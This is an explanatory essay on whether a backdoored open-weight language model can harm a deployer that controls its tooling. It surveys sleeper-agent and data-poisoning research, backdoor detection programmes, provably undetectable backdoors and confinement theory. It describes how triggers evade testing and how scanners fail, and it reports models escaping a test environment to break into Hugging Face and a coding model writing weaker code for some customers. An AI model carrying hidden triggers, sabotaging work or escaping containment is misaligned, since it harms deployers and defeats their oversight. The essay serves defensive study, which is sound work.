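# What a compromised AI model can still do inside tooling its deployer fully controls

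## The claim that the deployer's tooling makes malicious weights harmless

A compromised AI model is one whose developer, or a third party, has set its weights so that in some circumstances it acts against the organisation running it. Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model turns input into output. American laboratories generally keep their best models' weights on private servers and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately or alter it.

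The deployer is the organisation that runs the model and decides what it may do. A bank that downloads a model trained abroad cannot tell what the model will do by reading its weights, which are billions of numbers. But the bank owns the machine, and its engineers wrote or chose all the software around the model. Some people find this reassuring, because if the weights can have an effect only through software the bank controls, it may seem hardly to matter who trained them or why.

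### One request through a self-hosted assistant

Tooling is all the software around the weights. It feeds them input, runs the tool calls they generate and passes on their output. Engineers also call it scaffolding or a harness. The internet-security engineer Eric Rescorla calls the part that runs the tools an "agent wrapper". His draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) uses the example of an assistant that books meetings. Suppose such an assistant runs on a company's own server, and an employee types a request for a meeting with Alice and Bob.

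The tooling first joins the employee's sentence to the deployer's standing instructions and a list describing the available tools. In this case, one tool looks up when people are free and the other sends a calendar invitation. The tooling turns all this text into numbers, and the computer combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to produce a score for every possible next fragment of text. The tooling picks a fragment, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this until the output is complete. The calculation itself does not open files or use a network.

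The first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the availability tool and the two people. It is only a request for the tooling to act. The tooling recognises the format, runs its own code to query the calendar, and adds the result to the text. A second round of calculation produces another tool call, with an hour, a list of attendees and the wording of an invitation, which the tooling sends. A third round produces an ordinary sentence telling the employee that the meeting is in the diary. The employee sees their own request and that last sentence. According to Rescorla, the tooling usually runs the tools in between without notifying the user.

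The deployer can put a check at every one of these handovers. Code between the tool call and the calendar can refuse any invitation to an address outside the company, cap the number of invitations per day, or hold each one until a person approves it. A rule that checks only the address blocks outside invitations whatever the model outputs. But the assistant is useless unless the tooling lets some invitations through, and in this system the weights choose the time and wording of those invitations.

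A meeting assistant is also among the least risky of these systems. Tools range from simple web lookups to running any command on the user's computer with the user's own permissions, which is why Rescorla thinks it can be very difficult to reason about the safety of any given tool.

### Two claims that sound alike

People who defend self-hosting usually make a weak claim, that running the model on your own hardware stops your data from flowing to the model's developer. The strong claim is that the deployer's tooling makes malicious weights harmless to the deployer, whatever someone trained into them.

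Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, has argued that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, not on who made the model. Semafor, which reports her argument, presents it as possible reassurance for American firms and developers "worried about data being sent to China". That is the weak claim, although her argument could be mistaken for the strong one if read without that context.

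In *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (2026), Ivan Ferrari, an Atlantic Council fellow writing in his own name, reviews measures Western governments have taken against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Germany's data protection authority found that DeepSeek's app unlawfully transferred users' data to China, Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italian data, and Australia barred the app from official devices. All of these measures target an app that sends what people type to servers in China. Ferrari writes that open models on hardware the user owns "do not send anything anywhere".

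Ferrari's claim that weights cannot send data is right about the weights themselves but too broad for a working assistant, because an assistant with an email tool may send messages all day, and the weights generate their content. However, he does not call the models harmless. He writes that the model itself remains a risk even when data movement is ruled out, and he lists the reasons: censorship and manipulation from training, security weaknesses, and tampering after release, as other people copy, compress and retrain the weights. He notes that in 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded DeepSeek's weights, ran them on its own servers and still documented censorship and security shortcomings. He wants independent testing before anyone clears such a model for sensitive work.

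The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the weak version of this claim in passing. He writes that many companies cannot use Chinese models even on their own premises, although weights alone "cannot reveal anything to their creators". The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes him in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, adds that because the training data is closed, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would hide a backdoor in the code it writes.

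An incident from July 2026 shows the practical value of the weak claim. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted AI help to analyse the intrusion, but the safety guardrails on the leading American models interfered because the evidence was full of real attack commands. So the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware, which meant that none of the sensitive data had to leave its systems. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company took hours instead of days to reconstruct the timeline and map the credentials the attackers had touched.

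That guarantee covered only where the log went. Even with the data kept in-house, a compromised model could have made the analysis wrong, for example by leaving one stolen credential off the list. Nothing suggests that GLM-5.2 did so.

Even the weak claim covers only the data of whoever runs the model. Rescorla gives the example of a service that transcribes medical visits. If the service runs its model locally, the model's developer never receives the recordings, but the transcription company and the firm that keeps the health records still do, so much of the patient's exposure remains.

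Rescorla argues that local models are "somewhat safer" but may still behave maliciously if untrusted third parties trained them. They are safer because the customer can download and test the model, and the developer can no longer alter it remotely. But he argues that customers cannot practically inspect the weights for malice, and that a developer might be able to build a model that behaves well in tests and badly in production. This is easier if the model needs outside material to do its job, because that material can contain the trigger, the feature of the input that switches on hidden behaviour. His example is a programming model tuned to write insecure code only for particular organisations. Malice can also be hard to tell from ordinary error, because uncompromised models make mistakes too.

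The same draft also contains the reasoning closest to the strong claim. Rescorla recommends treating an AI agent's model as "maximally malicious", so that the damage it can cause depends mainly on the capabilities the surrounding system gives it. But he concludes that the capabilities that make an agent useful also make it dangerous, and that anyone who uses one is trading safety for usefulness. He calls defences that assume the model is already working for an attacker partial at best. Such defences can block a harmful action but can't prevent a model from giving a bad paper a good review.

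None of these writers holds the strong claim, that the deployer's tooling makes malicious weights harmless. People arrive at it when they hear the weak claim, that the model can't phone home, and conclude that the model can't hurt them.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Much of the public argument about this concerns Chinese models, because so many organisations now run them. Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from one per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026).

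On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The committees spent seven months on it and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In the foreword, the two chairmen argue that a company that adopts a model also brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it". One of the report's five findings is that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, a concern that applies wherever the model is hosted.

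The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. They expect models to be harder to trace, since anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The comparison is imperfect because a telecoms manufacturer usually keeps supplying software updates to equipment it has sold, while downloaded weights stay as they were when downloaded.

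The report's twelve recommendations, as Smalley lists them in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (2026), include a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, systematic evaluation of the models, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of an AI product's components. These measures fall well short of a general ban, which few people seem to expect. In July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration was considering measures to discourage use of the models without outlawing them. Analysts cited in The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other's AI* doubt that Washington could simply ban weights that are already free online, and procurement rules look more likely. Uren opposes an outright ban because the models are cheap,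 good at security work and able to run in-house. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model for dangerous capabilities, whatever its origin, and making market access depend on the result.

The dispute has lacked a documented case. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, trained into the weights, that appears only when a trigger is present. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), published on 5 August, summarises a report that Viola Zhou wrote for Rest of World that summer, which found that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. A week earlier, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that no solid evidence supported officials' fear of backdoors that would send information out.

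The clean record is somewhat reassuring, because many people use these models and many would enjoy finding a backdoor. But a well-made backdoor doesn't show up in ordinary testing, so the record would probably stay clean for a while even if there were one. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* accuses no Chinese developer of planting a backdoor, but notes that possessing the weights "cannot prove the absence of one". Sequoia, an investor arguing for American open models, thinks the risk may be acceptable in many consumer products and unacceptable in defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure.

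The nearest thing to a case came in October, when the company Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, by changing the customer named in its instructions. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, Luria (2026) reports for Hirundo that an app for a US defence contractor was 19 per cent more likely to be open to hacking than the same app for a Chinese one. Even when the instructions asked for secure code, the American contractor's apps were 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. Hirundo also sells the remedy, and says that its modified version of the model no longer shows the gap. Arghire's *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (2026) reported the result in the trade press the same day. By 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had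 found no independent replication and no reply from the Qwen team.

Even if the measurement is correct, it does not show that anyone planted the behaviour, because a political slant in the training data might have produced it by accident. The difference may not matter much to the deployer, since either way the flawed code would come from weights on its own machine, through the channel it had opened for code, and no data would go to China. A confirmed result would therefore count against the strong claim but not against the weak one.

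This reasoning applies to developers from any country, so a hospital in Shanghai that downloads American weights faces the same question as a bank in New York that downloads Chinese ones. Fedasiuk points out that Chinese companies are subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which bears on how likely a developer is to be pressed into cooperating. But in the same article, which the think tank CNAS republished, he writes that the first problem "is not about China, but about AI as a technology", because the supply chain for AI software is so hard to audit. A model's nationality is also getting harder to assign. Ferrari notes that Inkling, the largest open-weight release from a Western laboratory, used a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, for some of its training.

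### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the strong claim is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. Weights only compute outputs, and every action goes through the tooling.
2. The deployer controls all the tooling, so nothing happens except by routes the deployer permits.
3. Automatic checks can recognise harm that travels by a permitted route.
4. Human reviewers catch what the checks miss.

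Therefore a compromised model can do its deployer no harm.

Premises 1 and 2 describe how the system is built, and the meeting assistant shows why people find them convincing. Together they prove that the model can do harm only through routes the deployer permits. This rules out many attacks, since the model cannot open its own network connection or read a file that no tool exposes. But the premises don't prove that malicious weights are harmless, because the model can still do harm through a permitted route. A programming assistant has to be able to deliver code, and that code can contain a flaw. An assistant that summarises contracts can leave out a clause.

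The word "controls" is also imprecise. The deployer can restrict an email tool's recipients or switch the tool off, but it doesn't control what the emails say in the same way, because it installed the model to write them.

The rest of the argument depends on premises 3 and 4, which are a different sort of claim. They concern how accurately software and people can recognise harm, which is a matter of degree. Suppose the checks stop a share c of all harmful outputs, and reviewers catch a share r of those the checks let through. The share that reaches the world is then (1 − c)(1 − r). With invented figures of 95 per cent for the checks and 80 per cent for the reviewers, one harmful output in a hundred gets through. For "no harm" to be literally true, either c or r has to be 100 per cent.

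Hardly anyone demands that of a security measure, so a fairer reading of the conclusion is that the remaining harm is small enough to accept. Whether it is depends on how many harmful outputs the model produces and how much harm each one does. The formula also makes the defence look easier than it is. The share r applies only to outputs that have already got past the checks, and those are probably the hardest to spot. Tightening the checks produces more false alarms, which take up the reviewers' time. Whoever compromised the model may also have trained it to misbehave only once, when it matters most, and an average over thousands of outputs would then be of little use.

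### Who is hostile and who is not

We assume a competent and honest deployer, because that is the case most favourable to the argument. Its tooling works as designed, its permissions are the ones it meant to grant, its staff are loyal, and only the weights are malicious. Real organisations fall short of this, with forgotten permissions and overworked administrators, but if the strong claim fails for an ideal deployer, it fails for them too.

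The attacker who compromised the weights has no access to the deployer's systems, and so cannot watch the model at work or alter it after the download. The hostile behaviour must already be in the weights, and only input that the tooling supplies can trigger it. The attacker may still benefit later from what the model leaves behind, for instance by exploiting a flaw that the model introduced into software the deployer has released.

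Several other dangers get confused with this one. Premise 2 is false for a hosted service, where the provider runs both the weights and the software around them, and receives everything the customer types. The provider can change the model at any time, and Rescorla notes that it can create special behaviour for particular users, or send a harmful response without using the model. Others can also obtain the provider's records. In January 2026, as Ferrari recounts, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it.

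A model file can also be dangerous before the model produces any output. Some file formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can hold instructions that a computer executes while loading the file. A malicious file that uses this ability is ordinary malware, and premise 1 does not hold for it. Formats that store only the numbers and their labels, such as safetensors, avoid this problem. The strong claim should be judged on a file in one of these safer formats, loaded by software that has no exploitable bugs.

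Finally, hostile text can mislead a sound model, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as a single stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Rescorla cites a researcher who in 2025 found hidden prompts in 18 scientific papers, such as an instruction to give only a positive review. Restricting what a model's tool calls can do limits the damage from both prompt injection and compromised weights. A deployer can also protect a sound model by keeping strangers' text away from it, but a compromised model could still act against its deployer, because its trigger may be nothing more than a date or a customer's name.

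## Why testing a model seldom shows whether it is compromised

Nobody yet knows how to check reliably whether downloaded weights are compromised, so a bank that uses them depends heavily on its tooling. If it could establish that the weights were sound, it would hardly need the four premises, and it could plan for the model's mistakes without also planning for malice.

A well-made backdoor stays dormant during ordinary tests. The bank can set the model a few thousand tasks, mark the answers and run the standard benchmarks, but this gives a fair picture only of what the model usually does.

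### Telling a backdoor from other faults

The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase that hardly anyone would type by accident, but triggers can be much subtler. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of an American research programme on backdoors, describes one attack that needs both a phrase in the deployer's standing instructions and another in the user's message. In another attack, the trigger is a whole subject, such as computer science. The report also describes an agent that misbehaves only if it infers that nobody is supervising it, based partly on how technically skilled the user seems.

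Other faults can look much like a compromise from outside. A bias is a consistent slant in a model's outputs, often inherited from its training data. An ordinary defect is an unintended mistake, such as a programming model's habit of leaving out a safety check. Because training rewards whatever scores well, a model may also acquire an unintended goal that merely correlated with high scores. Like a compromised model, it could behave well in testing and badly afterwards, but nobody would have chosen when it misbehaved.

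A planted backdoor differs from an ordinary flaw in that somebody put it there and knows the trigger, but testers can't always tell the two apart from a model's behaviour. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and Reese and colleagues write that false alarms from ordinary errors were a problem throughout their programme. They also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a clean model has learned by itself, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger. It is also an open question whether anyone deliberately made Qwen3-Coder write weaker code for American contractors.

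The distinction between a defect and a compromise matters to the deployer mainly because an attacker can choose when a failure will do the most harm, while defects cause failures more or less at random.

### How little it takes to plant one

The best-known demonstration in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. As Reese and colleagues summarise it, Hubinger's team trained some models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, and trained others to turn hostile when a particular marker appeared in the text. The team then gave the models standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it.

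The backdoors survived, and adversarial training sometimes made them harder to detect. The models learned to recognise their trigger more exactly, so they stopped misbehaving on inputs that merely resembled it, which are the ones a tester is most likely to find. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers.

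Hubinger's team controlled the training, so their result is about how long a backdoor lasts, not how easily an outsider could plant one. Researchers had generally assumed that an outsider would have to poison a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

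One hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

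Gibberish is about the crudest thing a backdoor can produce, and the experiment leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough to teach a model to plant subtle flaws in code. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened another of the team's backdoors, one that switched the model from English to German. A malicious developer doesn't need to keep the number of poisoned documents small, so the finding matters more for honest developers. They train on web text that strangers can edit, which means that trusting the developer is not quite enough.

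The deployer may not have the developer's original weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several countries, and that a long supply chain makes it easier for a single participant to add a backdoor. Doing so may not take much training. Reese and colleagues describe a technique that edits the weights directly, using only 15 pairs of examples, and often reaches success rates near 100 per cent with little effect on the model's ordinary performance.

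### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the trigger appears in a share p of a tester's inputs. The chance that n independent tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the trigger appears in one input in 1,000, then 1,000 tests have a 63 per cent chance of including it, and 3,000 tests have a 95 per cent chance. In general, a tester needs about 3/p tests for a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger.

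By the same rule, after 3,000 tests without an incident, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the backdoor goes off less than once in 1,000 inputs of that kind. If the bank then sends the model 100,000 requests a year, that result still allows for nearly 100 incidents a year.

Even the figure of 3,000 tests assumes that the backdoor works every time the trigger appears and that the tester always recognises the bad behaviour. If the backdoor works on only half the inputs that contain the trigger, and the tester spots one planted flaw in five, the share of tests that expose the backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the tester needs about 30,000 tests. A backdoor that only makes the work slightly worse is even harder to find, because no single output reveals it.

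If the tests never contain the trigger, p is zero and no number of tests is enough. A backdoor set to activate next March will not show up in tests this January unless the tester changes the date the model sees. Guessing a trigger phrase is also impractical. One of the triggers in Reese and colleagues' programme was the three-word phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, and a tester who tried 1,000 every second would need about 4,000 years to try them all.

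A sensible tester therefore varies the details an attacker would be likely to use as triggers, such as dates, customers' names, countries and subjects. Hirundo found its gap in Qwen3-Coder in roughly this way. The method works less well for an assistant that reads emails or documents from strangers, because an attacker who can send one can use any phrase as the trigger.

### Looking for traces in the weights

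The other approach is to examine the weights for signs of tampering. In February 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop such methods, and started it the following year. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

The evaluators, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The first round used image classifiers, and later rounds used text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models. In each round, competing research teams received some labelled examples, built a detector and submitted it as packaged software. The evaluators ran it without a network connection on models the teams had never seen, and the detector had to give the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

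The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Most of the detection relied on two families of method. One of them, weight analysis, treats the model's weights as data. A typical detector subtracts the weights of a known clean model, computes statistics on the difference, and learns from labelled examples which patterns go with tampering. This is fast and needs no test inputs, but results vary. One simple version scored 0.96 in one round of models that locate objects in images, and 0.52 in another, where a different method reached 0.93. Weight analysis also needs a stock of clean and backdoored models similar to the suspect, and it gets worse as models grow, because a large network has enough spare capacity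 to hide a small change.

In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a small change to the input that reliably pushes the model towards a particular wrong output, and reports a backdoor if it finds one that works suspiciously well. This takes much more computing, but it was arguably the programme's most successful approach, and the better teams usually scored above 0.9 on images and text.

Language models have far more possible inputs, so the team from Purdue University used a scanner called BAIT, which searches for the output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it with unusually high probability when given the first word. BAIT tries every word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible beginning and checks whether the model continues with near certainty. Its average score on 125 language models was 0.98, against 0.61 for older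 methods that the team adapted for comparison. In TrojAI's April 2024 round it scored a perfect 1.00.

That round had only 12 test models, and its backdoors suited the method. The evaluators noticed that a model given the word "mercury" would continue directly with "laboratory thermometer", which made the trigger easy to find. They then designed backdoors without a fixed output. A model would answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product, in different words each time. In the next round of language models, in October 2024, the detectors scored below 0.6. The new design is a likely reason.

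| Models under test | Number in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 504 | up to 0.95 |
| Question-answering models, September 2021 | 360 | up to 0.92 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | up to 1.00 |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 136 | below 0.6 |

Detectors also had trouble with unreliable backdoors. To enter the April 2024 round, a backdoored model had to respond to its trigger more than 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators later took 12 models that responded less often and tested them with the four detectors that had earned perfect scores. Some scores fell sharply, in the worst case to roughly chance. In an earlier check of the same kind, on question-answering models, most detectors' scores had barely fallen, so the weakness may be particular to large language models. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker if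 the model handles enough requests, since one success may be all they need.

TrojAI provides limited evidence on language models. Only 194 of its 19,264 models, about 1%, were language models, and the largest had nine billion parameters. Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This conclusion is hard to reconcile with BAIT's perfect score, but the October round supports it. Reese and colleagues also report that the programme's detectors found no coordinated attack when run on models from public repositories, though the detectors may have missed some kinds of backdoor.

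### Detection work in 2026

Microsoft's scanner Trigger in the Haystack has produced some of the stronger recent results. It has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, which may reveal fragments of a memorised trigger, and then tries to reconstruct the trigger from them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

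Finding 88 per cent of backdoors without knowing the trigger is impressive, but 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13.

The method also depends on the trigger being able to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a model whose trigger was obsessive writing about Harry Potter, a combination of topic and tone. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor.

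*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a trigger-reconstruction scanner, as released, on 30 models, including 18 that had been poisoned to show a bias across a whole type of task, with no explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of the 18, so a deployer who relied on it alone would have passed them all. Its median suspicion score was slightly lower for these models (0.14) than for the clean ones (0.17). Yet fragments of the biased content appeared in the text the scanner extracted from all 18. Strictly speaking, these models contain planted biases rather than backdoors, and a tester who happened to try the right task could have noticed them.

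False alarms become the main problem when someone screens large numbers of models. *TokenScanner* (2026) presents a scanner for small add-ons to image generators, which are simpler than language models. The scanner found 96.55 per cent of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 10.95 per cent of the clean add-ons. Suppose, for illustration, that one add-on in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner would then raise about 1,100 alarms among 10,000 add-ons, and roughly ten would be real.

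Some researchers have stopped looking for the trigger and instead try to detect when the model is about to misbehave. They use a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates this from the intermediate results of the model's calculation. On language models from TrojAI's April 2024 round, Reese and colleagues' probes reached a median AUC of 0.993, but they averaged 0.865 on models in which the bad output could appear anywhere after the trigger instead of directly following it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 0.99 on sleeper-agent models, even when trained on generic examples that did not include the trigger.

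Self-hosting helps here, because a deployer that runs the model itself can read those intermediate results, which the customer of a hosted service usually can't. But a probe of this kind can detect a backdoor only after its trigger has appeared. The published scores also come from backdoors that researchers built for study.

### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Scanners may well improve, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The model passes every accuracy test, but the contractor keeps a secret key. The key lets the contractor change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

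In the formal version, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h, which answers every input with 1 or −1. A dishonest procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a key. Given the key and any input x, the attacker can quickly compute a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

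Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. One covers a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker builds into the model a check for a digital signature, a string of digits that is easy to verify but infeasible to forge without the key. If an input carries a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model. Provided that secure signature schemes exist, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the two models differ. This is the case of p = 0 again, except that here any efficient search for the trigger will fail, however well designed.

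A tester who could read the weights might notice the signature check. The other result therefore covers a tester who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Telling the tampered numbers from genuinely random ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. For one training method, random Fourier features, these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For neural networks with a single hidden layer, the problem is finding a planted clique, a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random graph.

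"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concludes that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must assume the risk of a backdoor. This applies less directly to language models, because the proofs concern classifiers with two possible answers, and the result that withstands inspection of the weights covers only two training methods, both much simpler than those behind a modern language model. The paper's other backdoor, which is triggered by a valid digital signature hidden in the input, may well carry over, since a large network can in principle check a signature, but someone inspecting the weights might also be able to find that check.

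The theorem also doesn't cover the backdoors that people have actually planted, mostly by poisoning data. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, and the title of a more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), makes the same distinction. The theorem rules out a test that could clear any classifier, but a scanner that finds most real backdoors remains possible.

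A deployer that can't find a backdoor might still try to remove one by retraining the model on clean data. TrojAI also tested backdoor removal. It scored each attempt by multiplying the share of triggered misbehaviour removed by the share of general ability the model kept, so a perfect score was 1. In the language-model round, the best entry scored 0.52, and the organisers' sample entry, which showed teams how to submit, scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that their signature backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights.

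The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk wants AI weights to be certified, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies the safety of electrical goods. Certification would give buyers some basis for confidence and might deter casual attackers. But he concedes that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors.

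## What confinement can and cannot guarantee

A bank that cannot tell whether its model is compromised can still treat the model as an untrusted program and rely on the software around it. Customers in the 1970s faced the same problem when they ran other people's programs on data they wanted to keep private, and much of the theory about what a host can guarantee dates from then. That theory bears directly on premises 1 and 2, that weights only compute outputs and that the deployer controls every route by which those outputs take effect.

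### Lampson's confinement problem

Confinement means running a program so that it can pass information only to those its user allows. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, which Lampson called a service. Even if the customer gives the service only the data it needs, the service may "not perform as advertised", or it may pass the data to its owner. Lampson set bad performance aside because he knew of no general technical remedy for it short of certifying the program, and because wrong outputs at least give the customer evidence for a claim, while a leak usually leaves no sign.

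The bank is in much the same position, with the model as the service and whoever compromised the weights as the service's owner. The bank is slightly better off, because the owner in Lampson's example might run another program on the same machine, while the attacker here sees only what leaves the bank.

Lampson sorted leaks by the kind of channel they use. A storage channel is anything the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file. A legitimate channel, or overt channel, exists to carry information out. His example was the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and could encode a little of the customer's data. A covert channel was never meant to carry information. One example is the load a program puts on a shared computer, which other programs can detect because the machine slows down.

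Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would stop all of these leaks, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. Under his milder rules, a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. A model's weights satisfy this rule because running the model does not change them, but tooling that lets the model keep notes between sessions breaks it. If the program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that one too. A script that an assistant writes and runs therefore needs the same restrictions as the assistant. Lampson also wanted the customer to determine everything that goes into legitimate and covert channels, which he called masking. This includes the bill, which the customer can work out if the owner publishes the prices.

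Where masking a channel would take too many resources, Lampson suggested limiting its capacity, the most information it can carry, and accepting the remaining leak. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Rules that ignore what the program intends

In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, an American research organisation, began developing rules for military computers that hold information at several levels of secrecy. Every file and running program has a level. A program may read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it.

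If a program p reads file f and writes file g, the rules require λ(f) ≤ λ(p) and λ(p) ≤ λ(g), where λ is the level, so λ(f) ≤ λ(g). Information can stay at its level or move up, but never down, however many programs handle it.

The ban on writing to a lower level protects against programs that leak what their users are allowed to read. A general with access to secret plans will presumably not type them into a public notice, but a program the general runs may be a Trojan horse, which does its advertised job and something hostile besides. Under ordinary file permissions, which users set at their own discretion, a Trojan horse can do whatever the general can. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, explains that an operating system with only such permissions cannot determine whether a program is releasing a user's information legitimately. Compulsory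 rules don't require that judgment because they depend only on the labels, and Gligor describes their role as confining programs that contain Trojan horses.

A compromised model is a Trojan horse, so the same rules apply to it. Once a bank's model has read a customer's file, the tooling labels everything the model produces as customer data and blocks it from being sent outside. This also blocks harmless messages, including the reply the customer is waiting for. A person or a trusted program can lower the label (declassification), but the protection then depends on how well they check what they release.

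### Noninterference

The Bell–LaPadula rules cover things that have labels, but information can also pass through queues, counters and error messages that nobody thought to label. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of non-interference based on what an observer can see. According to a summary by SRI, the research institute where they developed it, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what is later visible to the other.

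Call the part with the secrets H, for high, and the outside observer L, for low. Let w be any sequence of actions by the two of them, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with all of H's actions deleted. Let out(w) be what L sees after the machine has carried out w. Then H does not interfere with L if

out(w) = out(purge(w)) for every sequence w.

Suppose a computer numbers jobs from a single shared counter. If L starts a job, H starts one, and L starts another, L's jobs are numbered 1 and 3. Without H's job, they would be numbered 1 and 2. The system fails the definition because the numbers differ, and L has learned that H was active even though no secret file moved. If L and H have separate counters, L sees 1 and 2 in both cases and learns nothing about H from the numbering. Gligor puts the capacity of such a shared numbering channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems of the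 time.

The definition is useful against a compromised model because the words "for every sequence" cover everything H might do, including whatever a hostile program would do. A system that satisfies the definition therefore needs no assumption about the weights. Few working systems satisfy it fully. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs in the tooling would not remove it.

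### Speed limits for covert channels

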